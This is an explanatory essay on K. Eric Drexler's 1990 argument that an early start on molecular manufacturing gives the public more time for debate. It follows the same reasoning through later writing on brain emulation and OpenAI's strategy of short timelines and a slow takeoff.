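# Does starting to develop a powerful technology early give the public more time to debate it?

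## Drexler's 1990 argument and what it claims

In 1990 the American engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that the sooner serious work began on a technology he called molecular manufacturing, the longer the public would have to debate it. People may want to debate a technology before it exists if it could do a great deal of good or harm. The common intuition is the opposite of Drexler's, that a late start gives them more time because it puts the technology further off. Other writers have since made arguments like Drexler's about computer simulations of brains and about AI, and critics have attacked the reasoning on several grounds.

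### Molecular manufacturing

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced general readers to molecular manufacturing, which Drexler and others later called atomically precise manufacturing. Nearly all manufacturing so far, from chipping flint to etching silicon, has handled atoms in bulk. Drexler expected that molecule-sized machines would instead build objects with atomic precision, putting individual atoms and molecules where a designer wanted them. His evidence that this could work came from living cells, where structures called ribosomes follow instructions in RNA to build complex molecules called proteins.

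Drexler called the general-purpose building machine an assembler, and an assembler able to copy itself a replicator. At first he pictured swarms of them working together like microbes. According to the Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, he later gave up the swarms for a desktop apparatus about the size of a microwave oven, which would turn pure industrial chemicals into finished products. (The Foresight Institute is an organisation that Drexler co-founded in 1986 to promote the benefits of such technologies and help people avoid the dangers.)

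Nobody has yet built a general-purpose assembler, and scientists dispute whether anyone could. Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003) contains the best-known exchange on the question, in which the chemist Richard Smalley of Rice University disputed Drexler's whole scheme. MIT Technology Review reported from a Foresight meeting that many other researchers preferred to ignore it. Thirty years after *Engines*, the Foresight Institute's $250,000 prize for a working nano-scale robotic arm and computing device was still unclaimed. Drexler's argument about timing therefore remains untested on the technology for which he made it. Later writers have instead assessed whether its reasoning is sound.

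### Why Drexler feared abuse more than accidents

Time was already a large part of Drexler's thinking in 1986, when he wrote at length about replicators that escape and multiply, the danger that became famous as "gray goo". He thought that even a careful developer would face a period of danger, because a harmful replicator would be far easier to design than a system that could stop it, much as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. His remedies included sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, assemblers that could make only approved products, and hiding the records of how the first assemblers came about. He admitted that such measures would only delay independent development.

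By 1990 Drexler had come to think that deliberate abuse was a greater danger than accidents. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit (1991) gave the fullest account of why in *Unbounding the Future*. In the Foresight Institute's text of the chapter *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, they compare the usual gray goo story to wiring a house with dynamite and trusting the safety catch. They argue that a replicator able to live in the wild would be very hard to design, and that there is little practical reason to design one. A factory replicator would be more like a car, which needs prepared fuel and cannot forage for it in a forest. They quote the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, who adds that a machine able to make all its own parts from natural compounds would be harder to design and less economical. In their view, a simple rule against building replicators that can run on an abundant natural compound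 would remove most of the risk of an accident.

No design rule of this sort protects against someone who wants to do harm. The three authors expected that a state with molecular manufacturing could go from a working weapon prototype to mass production within days, and that it could make programmable "germs" for warfare. They found the prospect of an arms race terrifying. They proposed a mixture of regulation, arms control and joint research between countries, and said openly that its main purpose would be to gain time until someone could build defences.

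This change of emphasis explains why public debate came to matter so much. Careful engineers can prevent most accidents by themselves, but preventing abuse takes laws, treaties and mutual inspection among rival states. Politicians will not agree to sensible versions of these unless enough of the public understands what is at stake. The Foresight Institute's text of *Taking Action*, the afterword to the 1991 book, expresses hope for a well-informed public that supports sound policies and fear of a startled one that supports half-baked schemes.

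Drexler also thought that somebody would develop the technology anyway, because a ban in one country would send the work abroad and a ban in many would leave it to secret military programmes. Anyone who rejects this assumption will want to compare an early start with no start at all, but Drexler's argument compares it only with a later start.

### The argument itself

Drexler wrote a new afterword to *Engines* in 1990, when Oxford University Press published an edition of the book. Much of it deals with recent technical progress. In 1988 chemists had designed a protein from scratch, and researchers had used a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument with an extremely fine probe, to observe and modify individual molecules. Drexler wrote that he was promoting an understanding of nanotechnology and its consequences, not nanotechnology itself. But he had changed his mind about timing, and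 was "now persuaded" that an earlier start on serious development would mean a longer public debate.

At least one review, Foresight International's *Engines of Creation, Doubleday, New York, 1986*, took the book in much the same spirit, praising it as an attempt to plan how people might understand and regulate a technology "well before it actually exists". Still, the 1990 argument makes it hard to separate understanding a technology from promoting it, because if debate comes only with development, anyone who wants the debate has a reason to want the technology developed.

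The reasoning takes up only a few sentences in the afterword. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Serious public debate starts when serious development starts.
2. The earlier development starts, the poorer the technology base will be.
3. A poorer technology base means slower progress.
4. Therefore an earlier start leaves more time to consider the consequences.

Several of these terms need precise definitions, because a small change in meaning can make a premise true or false. *Serious development* means organised, funded work aimed at building the technology itself. It excludes background science, even when that science turns out to be useful. For example, the chemists who designed a protein in 1988 brought assemblers a little closer, but they were not running an assembler project. *Serious public debate* means sustained argument among the public, experts and lawmakers that could change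 decisions about the technology. The *technology base* is the tools, materials, computing power and know-how available to developers at a given time. *Arrival* is when the technology becomes able to do the large good or harm at issue. Molecular manufacturing would arrive some time after the first assembler, since Drexler expected the first assemblers to be slow and primitive.

By these definitions, neither serious development nor serious public debate had begun in 1990. When the Foresight Institute held its first conference in autumn 1989, there was "no established field to convene around" (Foresight Institute, *1989*). In the summer 1990 issue of *Whole Earth Review*, the journalist Simson Garfinkel challenged the technical basis of the idea and Drexler replied (Garfinkel, Drexler and Levy, 1990), but an exchange in a magazine of that kind had little connection to lawmakers and their decisions.

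Some of Drexler's allies wanted public debate to begin before development did. Shafer (1990), in *Feinberg Anxious for Policy Discussions*, reported that the physicist Gerald Feinberg was urging the institute to open the "broadest possible public debate" as quickly as possible, and feared it might already be getting too late for some of the technologies involved. If Feinberg's plan could have worked, the first premise is false as it stands, because a society that can hold a serious debate before any serious development does not need to start development to get one.

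Drexler's own later writing raises a further difficulty. In *Taking Action*, he and his co-authors say that people will take nanotechnology "really seriously" only once researchers have built a primitive assembler or a fairly capable molecular manipulator, a device for positioning molecules. They thought this would need a team from several disciplines, years of work, and at most a tenth of the cost of one Space Shuttle flight. In all four scenarios in the Foresight Institute's text of *Policy and Prospects*, another chapter of the book, the public and policymakers likewise begin to take the subject seriously only after a first assembler or manipulator exists. The first two scenarios end in catastrophe, the third ends in an arms race, and only the last turns out well. In one of the disastrous scenarios, advanced nanotechnology is "just around the corner" by the time legislators have passed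 their laws.

On this second account, debate starts with a demonstration, which may come years after the funding. The slow early period therefore counts as time for debate only if the first premise refers to the start of funded work. If it refers to the first working device, the time for debate depends on how quickly the technology develops from that device to arrival. Drexler expected progress to speed up in this later period, writing in 1986 that it would become "swift and dramatic" once engineers had advanced molecular machines. An early start might still lengthen this period, because computers and design software would be weaker than they would be later, but the second and third premises would then have to hold for this period in particular.

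### Time for debate and time until arrival

The conclusion concerns *time for debate*, the years between the start of serious public debate and the technology's arrival. Readers can easily mistake it for a claim that an early start delays the technology. That would be a claim about *time until arrival*, the years between now and arrival, whether or not anyone is debating.

Suppose that serious development starts *s* years from now and takes *L*(*s*) years, so the technology arrives in *s* + *L*(*s*) years. If serious debate starts only when development does, the public has *L*(*s*) years for it. Drexler claims that *L*(*s*) shrinks as *s* grows, because a project that starts later has better tools. He makes no claim about how *s* affects the total time until arrival, *s* + *L*(*s*).

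The two quantities can easily move in opposite directions. If a project begun today would take thirty years, and one begun ten years from now would take twenty-five, then starting today gives five more years of debate and also brings arrival five years nearer. What happens in general depends on how much development time each year of waiting saves:

- If a year of waiting saves nothing, an early start brings arrival nearer and adds no time for debate at all.
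- If it saves something, but less than a year, an early start gives more time for debate and less time until arrival, as in the example.
- If it saves exactly a year, arrival comes on the same date whenever work begins, and an early start is pure gain for debate.

Waiting a year could conceivably save more than a year of work, so that the late starter finishes first, but this should be unusual. A team that has worked for ten years has its own results and can also use whatever tools the rest of the world has produced in that time. It should finish no later than a team that starts from nothing at that point, unless it has committed itself to a bad method or run out of money. So in most cases, an early start should leave the technology's arrival date unchanged or bring it forward.

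Public debate may need a live project to argue about, but other preparations may not. Researchers can improve medicine, computer security or methods of inspection while nobody is debating molecular manufacturing, and they lose those years if the technology arrives sooner. Drexler's argument assumes that years before the debate have no value. That simplification is reasonable for comparing debates, but poor for comparing how well prepared a society will be.

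Drexler did not rely on the argument from debate alone. In *Nanotechnology*, an appeal to the institute's members after the attacks of 11 September, Drexler (2001) still favoured speedy development but gave a different reason. The longer the world waits, he wrote, the better its infrastructure, the smaller the project needed, and the easier it would be to hide. He still relied on the second premise of 1990, since later developers have more to work with, but his worry was now concealment. In the same letter he estimated that it would take years, even decades, to work out methods of preventing abuse and turn them into official policy. That estimate is a reason both to want a long debate and to be uneasy about anything that brings the technology's arrival nearer.

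Supporters of an early start think Drexler's reasoning is broadly right, and some have other reasons for haste. Supporters of a later start reply that society would by then have more knowledge, stronger defences, and perhaps the better means of debate that Drexler hoped for. Others think the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the date of any one of them, because a defence is most useful when it comes before the danger.

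Much of the disagreement is about when debate begins, and whether funding work on a technology is enough to start it. People also disagree about whether work that begins early goes more slowly, and whether it stays slow until the technology arrives. Even if an early start adds years of debate, those years come when people know little about the technology, so a year of debate then may be less useful than a year shortly before it arrives.

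## The case for starting early

Drexler attached no numbers to his argument, so it is hard to tell how much extra debate an early start would allow, or how much sooner the technology would arrive. A simple model gives an idea of both effects. Drexler and his allies also opposed waiting because they thought that holding back would drive the work into secrecy rather than stop it.

### A model with invented numbers

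The model is only an illustration. Neither Drexler nor any later writer proposed it, and its numbers do not come from data. Suppose the technology base improves steadily, regardless of who works on what, and that this doubles a project's rate of progress every five years. Suppose also that the project is large enough that a team starting in year 0 would finish in year 30.

Let one unit of work be what the team could do in a year with the tools of year 0. In year *t* it then works at a rate of 2^(*t*/5) units a year. Adding up this rate from the starting year *s* to the year of arrival *A* gives the total work done:

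work = (5 / ln 2) × (2^(*A*/5) − 2^(*s*/5))

For the team that starts in year 0 and finishes in year 30, the second bracket is 64 − 1 = 63, and the whole project comes to about 454 units. A team that starts at any other time has the same amount to do, so for that team too the bracket must equal 63. Solving for the arrival date gives:

*A*(*s*) = 5 · log₂(2^(*s*/5) + 63)

| Start (year) | Arrival (year) | Years between |
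|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 10 | 30.3 | 20.3 |
| 20 | 31.5 | 11.5 |
| 30 | 34.9 | 4.9 |

If debate begins when the project does, the last column shows how long the public has to debate the technology before it arrives. Starting twenty years later cuts that time from 30 years to 11.5 and delays the technology's arrival by only 1.5 years.

The exchange is so lopsided because the early team has poor tools for its first twenty years and does only 24% of the job, about 108 units of work, in that time. The late team still has to do this work, but by year 30 its tools let it do 64 units a year. That rate is still rising, so it makes up the difference in about eighteen months. The early team does under 5% of the job in its first ten years, and a team that skips those years finishes only four months later.

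The trade-off becomes less favorable to Drexler over time. In year 0, delaying the start by a year delays arrival by 1/64 of a year, or about six days. By year 20, each further year of waiting delays arrival by about a fifth of a year, and by year 30, by half a year. In this model, a year of waiting always shortens the work by less than a year, so starting earlier always brings the technology somewhat nearer. At the beginning, though, the difference is so small that the extra debate has almost no downside.

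### What the result depends on

The result depends heavily on the pace of work doubling every five years, or improving by about 15% a year. That rate is well within the range estimated for real technologies. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) covers nearly the whole US patent system and gives rates from 1.9% a year for some skin treatments to 228.8% for a type of network software. If a project's pace improved by only 1.9% a year, starting twenty years later would delay arrival by about twelve years and shorten the debate by fewer than eight. At 228.8%, it would delay arrival by a few minutes and shorten the debate by practically the full twenty years.

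These figures are only a rough guide, because the researchers inferred them from how central each field's patents were. The figures also describe how fast products improve, which may differ from how fast a development team speeds up. But they suggest that Drexler's argument should work best where progress depends on software and computing, and poorly where it depends on equipment that hardly changes from one decade to the next; molecular manufacturing would need both the computing and the equipment.

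The size of the project matters too. If a team starting today could finish in ten years instead of thirty, a twenty-year delay would move arrival from year 10 to about year 21. The public would lose almost nine years of debate but have more than twice as long before the technology arrived. Someone who wants time to build defences might reasonably prefer the delay. This case is plausible, since Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit set their scenarios for the rise of nanotechnology in "perhaps, the next ten to twenty years".

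A less obvious assumption is that the early team keeps replacing its tools, which some projects cannot do. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues considered a researcher who buys one computer for a long calculation and keeps it to the end. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months (Moore's law). Any calculation that would take more than 26 months on today's machine then finishes sooner if the researcher waits and buys a better one. For a calculation of about 41 months, the best plan is to wait a year before starting, which gets it done about three months sooner.

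Spacecraft raise the same problem, since a probe mostly keeps the speed it had at launch and a faster one launched later may overtake it. In *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, Heller (2017) extended a 2006 calculation by Kennedy and found that the top speed of vehicles had doubled about every 15 years since 1804. If that continued, a journey that would take a century at today's speed would end soonest if the probe launched 33 years from now. Waiting would not bring an earlier arrival for journeys that would take less than about 22 years at today's speed.

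If the team in the model had to keep its original tools in this way, a project started in year 0 would finish in year 454, while one started in year 30 would finish in year 37. An early start would then be useless, because any sensible government would abandon the old project and begin again. But most development projects can replace their tools as they go, so only a team tied to a poor method is in the position of the slow probe.

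The model also assumes that the technology base grows by itself, so the pace of development depends on the available tools and very little on the people using them. Freitas and Merkle (2004) reject this view in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Robert Freitas is a nanotechnology researcher who, like Merkle, wants to see assemblers built. Their main example is the computer. Charles Babbage had detailed plans for a programmable mechanical computer by 1834, but nobody built it. Electrical relays were common by the 1850s, and the first working programmable digital computer, which Konrad Zuse built in 1941, used about 2,600 of them. Freitas and Merkle think a better search for designs and a clearer account of the benefits could have produced the computer almost a century earlier.

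If assemblers are like computers in this respect, the model greatly underestimates how much sooner an early start would bring them. In the table, twenty years of early work advance arrival by only eighteen months because the late team's better tools make up for nearly everything it missed, but better tools do not make up for a design that nobody has thought of. Freitas and Merkle expected early design work to speed up the first assembler, and gave this as an important motive for writing their book. They agree with Drexler about when to start, but the earlier arrival they wanted is close to what his critics fear.

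Two more assumptions favour Drexler's argument. The first is that effort is constant, so the early team's budget never grows as its results improve, and its work does not speed up the base. The second is that debate begins on the day the project starts. If it began only with the first working device, most of the slow early years would not count as time for debate.

### Why waiting might not stop the work

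The model compares two starting dates as if a society could simply choose between them. Drexler doubted that it could. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler went through the main ways of stopping research and rejected each. Scientists who refuse to do the work leave it to other scientists. Laws against it have force only where the public can get laws passed, so their greatest possible success would be to hand the lead to a more repressive state. A worldwide ban looked more promising to him, but he saw two obstacles that do not arise to the same degree with nuclear weapons:

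- Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes, which set them apart from ordinary industry. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each of them useful in medicine or business, and there is no natural place to draw the line.
- Reactors and weapons systems are large enough for inspectors to find. Dangerous replicators would be microscopic.

The remaining option was to suppress the research by force, which would mean conquering countries with nuclear weapons and then trusting the conqueror not to pursue it either.

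Five years later, he and his co-authors argued that a partly successful campaign against the technology would leave the work in worse hands. In the Foresight Institute's text of *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a moderately successful campaign pushes research out of public universities and into corporate and military laboratories. A more successful one pushes it out of the companies and into heavily classified programmes. An astonishingly successful one ends most of those too, and the programmes that survive belong to the most repressive governments.

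This matters for the 1990 argument because the public cannot debate a project it does not know about. If secret work begins while open work is on hold, the debate cannot start until the secret comes out, and by then the technology may be nearly finished. In the model, a secret team that started in year 25 with the same resources as an open one would finish in less than eight years. An open project that started in year 0 would finish nearly three years before the secret team, and one that started in year 20 would finish only about sixteen months before it. Drexler wanted the democracies to have a large enough lead that they could be careful, and starting in year 0 instead of year 20 roughly doubles that lead.

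Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, expects attempts to block research to fail, and to slow responsible groups more than reckless ones. Responsible groups would build the countermeasures, so a failed ban would leave the world with the weapons but no protection against them. He cites the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who says that Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and concludes that this is why German missiles later fell on London, rather than British missiles on Germany.

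The example is weak. Nearly seventy years separate the act from the missiles, and much else happened to British and German science in that time. The German missiles came from a state weapons programme, and a law against private experiments did not prevent Britain from having one. At most, the case shows a country falling behind after restricting its own citizens, not a ban driving research underground.

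The spread of nuclear weapons is better evidence, though it is mixed. The 1991 book notes that a second country had the bomb 49 months after the first, and three more within another fifteen years, even though each weapon needed large quantities of exotic material. This counts against the view that one country can keep a powerful technology to itself. But after more than four decades, by the book's count, at least seven countries had set off a nuclear device. Difficult materials, treaties and pressure from allies may have slowed the spread a good deal, and a delay of decades would be valuable even without the total success that Drexler and his co-authors demand.

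These writers argue against trying to stop the whole field, but none of them opposes every kind of delay. Drexler thought activists would play an important part in "selective, intelligently targeted delay" of particular threats. Freitas wants a moratorium or an outright ban on the most dangerous devices, above all replicators that could forage in the wild.

### The scenarios of *Unbounding the Future*

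In the chapter *Policy and Prospects*, Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit illustrated the danger of secrecy with four short stories about the future. All four start from what the authors took to be the conventional expectations of 1991, such as growing computer power, mounting environmental trouble and the relative economic decline of the United States. The course of each story then depends on what people do once a first assembler or molecular manipulator exists.

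The story about suppression bears most directly on Drexler's argument. In the Foresight Institute's text, researchers have built primitive assemblers and published their methods openly, as scientists normally do. Environmentalists see the technology as one more way for people to do harm. Some arms control groups present it as almost purely military, because this gives them the most political leverage. Companies that expect to lose business and unions that expect to lose jobs join the campaign. After a few years, public opinion in the industrial democracies has turned firmly against nanotechnology, and legislators pass laws to suppress it.

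The laws end only open research. No government can be sure that its rivals have stopped, and all of them have already heard a great deal about the military potential, so they set up secret programmes, some of them in democracies. Underground extremist groups also start work, which they can do because the hard experimental step is over. Once someone has an assembler, most of the remaining work is design, and a personal computer is powerful enough for that. After several years with little news, a catastrophe comes from somewhere beyond democratic control, and nobody has prepared for it.

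The cooperative scenario begins in almost the same way. Primitive assemblers appear, researchers publish their results, and the public starts to pay attention. But in this scenario the major economies know they depend on one another, their armed forces still cooperate, and the debate covers medicine and the environment as well as weapons. Worried military analysts set up classified programmes, but these fall behind because researchers who cannot talk freely to one another learn more slowly. Some people call for a halt but find no credible way to achieve one. The democracies hold the lead together. They use export controls left over from the Cold War to keep critical technology from dictatorships, and because their scientists work side by side, each country can see what the others are doing. People still argue fiercely, but their governments manage to make the necessary decisions.

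In one of the other two stories, everyone rushes ahead without considering the dangers until a military laboratory builds a replicator that consumes everything. The authors call this outcome absurd because published warnings already exist. In the other story, an isolated Japan builds the first manipulator and keeps its methods private. Europe and the United States build their own and also keep their methods private, and commercial secrecy turns into military secrecy. Strategists on all sides find many ways for the leading side to strike first, and they find that defences are possible in principle "but not in time".

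These stories are weak evidence for starting early. The authors say that scenarios are not predictions, and they chose both the events and the endings. The timing of the debate also can't explain the contrast that seems to help Drexler most. Debate starts just after the first assemblers in both the suppression story and the cooperative one, yet the first ends in disaster and the second in a richer and healthier world. The two stories differ in how fairly people describe the technology, whether researchers keep publishing, and how well the major powers were getting along beforehand.

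Late debate plays some part in the disaster. By the time the laws pass, the methods are in print and the remaining work is easy, so the ban comes too late to achieve anything. An earlier ban might have done better, at least for a while, though the authors would hardly welcome that conclusion. A longer debate might also have given people time to correct the one-sided picture before they voted. This reading is the most favourable to Drexler and is plausible, but nothing in the story requires it. A ten-year campaign to frighten people could just as well do more damage than a three-year one.

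The story also illustrates a risk of public debate. Governments begin their secret programmes partly because a loud public argument has convinced them that the technology would make formidable weapons. If a similar argument happened earlier, secret work could start earlier too. The authors knew of this danger, and their answer was to discuss the benefits in medicine, industry and the environment alongside the threats, so that governments would have reasons to cooperate. Their case therefore depends on the quality of the debate at least as much as on its length.

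There is a larger difference between suppressing a technology and starting it later. Banning a field signals that it is dangerous and important, turns its researchers into opponents, and gives every rival a reason to suspect cheating. A government that leaves molecular manufacturing out of its research budget for another ten years does none of this. It may still lose its lead if another country starts sooner, and Drexler's worry about concealment applies to any late start, because later projects can be smaller. But the chain of events in the suppression story depends on a ban, which a late start does not require.

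It is also unclear how much early debate was meant to accomplish in law. *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* says broad international regulation will not be possible until nanotechnology exists and people begin to see results. The Foresight Institute's text of *Taking Action* calls it premature to draft regulations or lobby Congress, and says the main task for the time being is to spread information. The immediate plan was for environmental groups, medical associations, unions and arms control experts to work out their positions in advance. This could be very useful, but it is preparation for later decisions, and groups can do at least some of it before anyone funds an assembler.

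In Drexler's 1990 argument, funded work begins openly decades before the first assembler, and the debate begins with it. None of the four stories describes this scenario, but *Engines of Creation* has the best material for one that would. Drexler observed there that checking an arms control agreement in this field would require each side's experts to inspect the other's laboratories constantly, a relationship as close as full cooperation. Rival countries would find such a relationship much easier to arrange around a slow project with little military value than around one a year or two from success. They would also need a project to share, which gives supporters of an early start a reason to begin that does not depend on how long the public debate lasts.

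## The same case made for brain emulation and for AI

Drexler's technology base included instruments, chemistry, software and computers. Writers who revived the argument in the 2010s narrowed this to computing power, which has a price that people can track from year to year. Drexler wanted an early start to add years between the beginning of work and the technology's arrival, while the later writers mostly hoped it would make the technology take effect more gradually once it worked, because the first systems would be few, slow and expensive.

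### Whole brain emulation

A whole brain emulation is a proposed computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) describes how researchers would scan a brain's structure in detail, build a software model from the scan and run it on suitable hardware, copying a human mind "without necessarily understanding it". Nobody has done this for a human brain, and it may not be possible even in theory. If it worked, an employer could copy an emulation of a skilled worker as easily as any other software, and faster computers could make the copies think faster than people.

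In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) asked whether brain emulation might be catastrophic and what policy could make it safer. They concluded that the risk probably depends on the order in which the research advances. They generally thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its impact more gradual.

An early brain emulation would need an enormous computer. If computing is still expensive, the emulation's owners can afford only a few copies, perhaps running more slowly than a living brain. The number and speed of copies then grow only as computers improve, which gives people years to argue about wages, legal rights and ownership. If the same software first works several decades later, when computing is cheaper, its owners might run millions of copies within weeks. In the slower case, the technology's large effects come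 some time after the first emulation, because a handful of expensive minds cannot do great good or harm.

The two authors also thought it might be safer if researchers could scan brains before they fully understood them. Many scans would then already exist when someone worked out how to turn them into running models, so the first population of emulations would be larger. The advantage may be that this population would also be more varied. Sandberg notes elsewhere that if scanning is the last step to succeed, a few brains may become the templates for a great many emulations. But the two authors call this prediction "weaker and more scenario-dependent" than the one about processors.

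Eckersley and Sandberg's other conclusions depend on computer security. If owners can protect their processing time from theft, emulation looks comparatively safe, and open research would make it safer. If thieves can easily take it, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between countries, and openness may add to the danger. Eckersley and Sandberg lean towards thinking that owners can protect it, so they tentatively recommend open science and open-source software. Drexler also preferred open research, but he worried that secrecy would hide the work from the public.

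### Sandberg's simulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate when emulation might come and how abruptly. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random, many times over, and counts the outcomes. Sandberg generated 100,000 imaginary futures, in each of which emulation has to wait for three things:

- **Hardware.** The model draws a level of detail for the simulation, which fixes how much computing it needs, and a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. Hardware is ready when the budget can buy enough computing. Future prices follow a curve that Sandberg fitted to past data and that eventually levels off.
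- **Scanning.** Serious research begins at some point in the next 30 years. From then on, a successful scan takes about ten years, give or take ten.
- **Neuroscience.** Turning scans into a working model starts at the same time, but its length is much less certain, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

Brain emulation becomes possible once hardware, neuroscience and scanning are all ready. Among the futures in which that happens, half reach it before 2064, the middle half between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% before 2040. Hardware is the last to be ready in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

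For public debate, which requirement for brain emulation is met last matters more than when it is met. If hardware comes last, researchers can emulate small animals for years before anyone has enough computing power to emulate a human, so the public gets plenty of warning. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough may be sudden, perhaps coming when most people think the field has made no progress for decades and is not worth watching.

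Sandberg measured abruptness by "overshoot", the number of emulations that a million dollars could run when the technology first works. He assumed that emulations could compete with human workers at roughly a million dollars each. When hardware comes last, overshoot is between 0.001 and 1. At 0.001, the first emulation costs a billion dollars, and the price has to fall a thousandfold before emulations can compete. That takes ten doublings of computing power per dollar, or 15 years if each doubling takes 18 months and 25 years if each takes two and a half years. The public would have that time to debate working emulations before they could take many people's jobs.

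The results are far more spread out when scanning or neuroscience comes last. Overshoot is below 1,000 in the densest half of the scenarios, but Sandberg gives several billion at the 25th percentile and 10^16 at the 10th. He is unsure how plausible these extremes are. They occur when the brain turns out to be surprisingly simple and the breakthrough comes after computing power has built up for a long time. This is an *overhang*, in which resources accumulate while something else holds a technology back, and progress is abrupt once that obstacle is gone.

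Sandberg did not report how the results change with the date on which research starts, but the structure of the model shows it. Let *H* be the year in which hardware is ready, *s* the year in which research starts, and *D* the years that scanning and neuroscience take. Emulation first works in year

*A* = max(*H*, *s* + *D*)

Suppose the hardware for emulation becomes affordable in 2060 (*H*) and the research takes 30 years (*D*). If research starts in 2020, it finishes by 2050, but emulation doesn't arrive until 2060, after 40 years of possible debate, when the budget buys just enough computing power. If research starts in 2050, emulation arrives in 2080, after 30 years of possible debate. By then, if computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, each dollar buys 256 times as much as in 2060.

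If hardware is the last requirement to be met, starting earlier adds years of debate without bringing emulation any nearer. When science is last instead, waiting a year saves no work, so starting a year earlier brings emulation a year nearer. The earlier start adds no time for debate beforehand, but it does reduce the overshoot. So when the danger of an abrupt change is greatest, an early start makes the change gentler but doesn't lengthen the debate. Someone who would rather have the extra 20 years before 2080 could reasonably choose to wait.

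The advice to scan brains before understanding them does not fit well with this, because it makes neuroscience more likely to come last, unless hardware comes even later. The safest order seems to be scans first, then models, then affordable computers.

Sandberg says readers should take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since the inputs are largely his own guesses. The results also change considerably with the assumed future of computing:

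| Computing power per dollar | Median date | Middle half of dates | Usually last | Futures in which hardware never suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, levelling off | 2064 | 2053–2080 | Hardware (56%) | 20% |
| Older data, levelling off | 2059 | 2047–2074 | Neuroscience (51%) | 51% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Hardware | None |

In *Computing cost floor soon*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that Sandberg had made the cost of computing level off at an absolute floor, which it approached by about 2040. Assuming steady exponential growth instead removes the floor but puts emulation about fifty years later, because the fitted curve follows the slower long-run trend rather than the rapid progress after 2000. In that version, hardware generally comes last and overshoots are mild, so an early start would be safe but also less necessary.

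### Bostrom's doubts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was less sure that emulation would bring a slow transition. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he discussed the question in terms of a *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to something far beyond it. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 27*, he found it unclear why emulations should make a takeoff slower. One possible reason is that they might use hardware less efficiently than other AI, which would leave less of it spare. Another is that they might be only faster and more numerous than people, not better thinkers. But a thousand fast copies of a good researcher could still change a lot quickly.

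Bostrom did agree that the order of the steps matters. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, another guide, reports his view that how much warning people get depends on whether scanning, hardware or modelling comes last. He also thought faster hardware progress was probably bad on balance, partly because it would leave a larger overhang. He agreed with Eckersley and Sandberg that plentiful computing is dangerous, but it does not follow that emulation is the right thing to hurry.

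A slow takeoff also has a cost in Bostrom's view. It may be easier to control, but it makes it more likely that several powers will end up competing, which he considered dangerous. And emulation might not be the end of the matter, because AI of another kind could follow and bring a second transition. With fast emulated minds already at work, the second should be less explosive than it would otherwise have been. Bostrom thought emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but was unsure about the two together. (Emulation research might also help someone to build brain-like AI first.)

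Emulation now looks less likely to be the technology that matters. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) concludes that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at mental work. The AI version of the argument has mattered far more in practice because the head of a leading developer made it.

### Short timelines and a slow takeoff

In February 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set out its strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post signed by its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI defines AGI as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman wrote that AGI could come soon or late (the *timeline*), and that the takeoff from the first AGI to more powerful successors could be slow or fast. Many at the company thought the safest of these four combinations was "short timelines and slow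 takeoff speeds" (Altman, 2023).

He preferred short timelines because they seemed "more amenable to coordination" and were more likely to lead to a slow takeoff, since there would be less of a compute overhang (spare computing power). If AGI comes after decades of falling chip prices, its developers can immediately make it much larger or run it in vast numbers, which they cannot do while chips are scarce and expensive. A slow takeoff would give researchers more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and give society more time to adapt.

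Altman did not explain the point about coordination, but a footnote suggests one explanation. He expected AGI to need so much computing power that nobody could build it unnoticed. A few large, visible projects can make agreements and check on one another. Drexler made a similar point in 2001, when he worried about small, easily hidden projects.

The preference involves a tradeoff that Altman did not try to measure. Suppose that hurrying brings AGI in year 5 instead of year 10, and that scarce chips stretch the takeoff from one year to three. Society then has two more years to adapt between the first AGI and far more powerful systems. But those systems arrive in year 8 instead of year 11, leaving three fewer years to prepare overall. Hurrying is worthwhile only if a year with the first AGI is worth much more than a year before it.

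Altman has some grounds for thinking that people learn mainly from working systems. He wrote that most expert predictions in the field had been wrong so far, which makes "planning in a vacuum very difficult". Drexler took nearly the opposite view, putting a high value on the slow early years, when nothing works yet and the public can think. If Altman is right, those years are worth little, and an early start has to be justified by what happens much later.

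In the post, Altman also expected the final stages to go quickly even if the takeoff started slowly, and thought the leading projects would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures. He thought it might become important for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increased the compute used to create new models. By his own reasoning, such a limit could create an overhang if chip production continued as before.

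### Iterative deployment

OpenAI aims to give society time through *iterative deployment*, releasing successive AI systems to the public so that people can adapt to each before the next. Its 2023 post says a gradual transition lets people, policymakers and institutions understand what is happening, experience the good and bad effects for themselves, and put regulation in place while the stakes are relatively low.

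The practice goes back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but at first released only in a smaller version. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company worried that people would use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It released larger versions over the following months. From June 2020 it gave developers and researchers access to the much stronger GPT-3 through an interface it controlled. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* reports that the misuse the company saw often took "different forms than we feared most".

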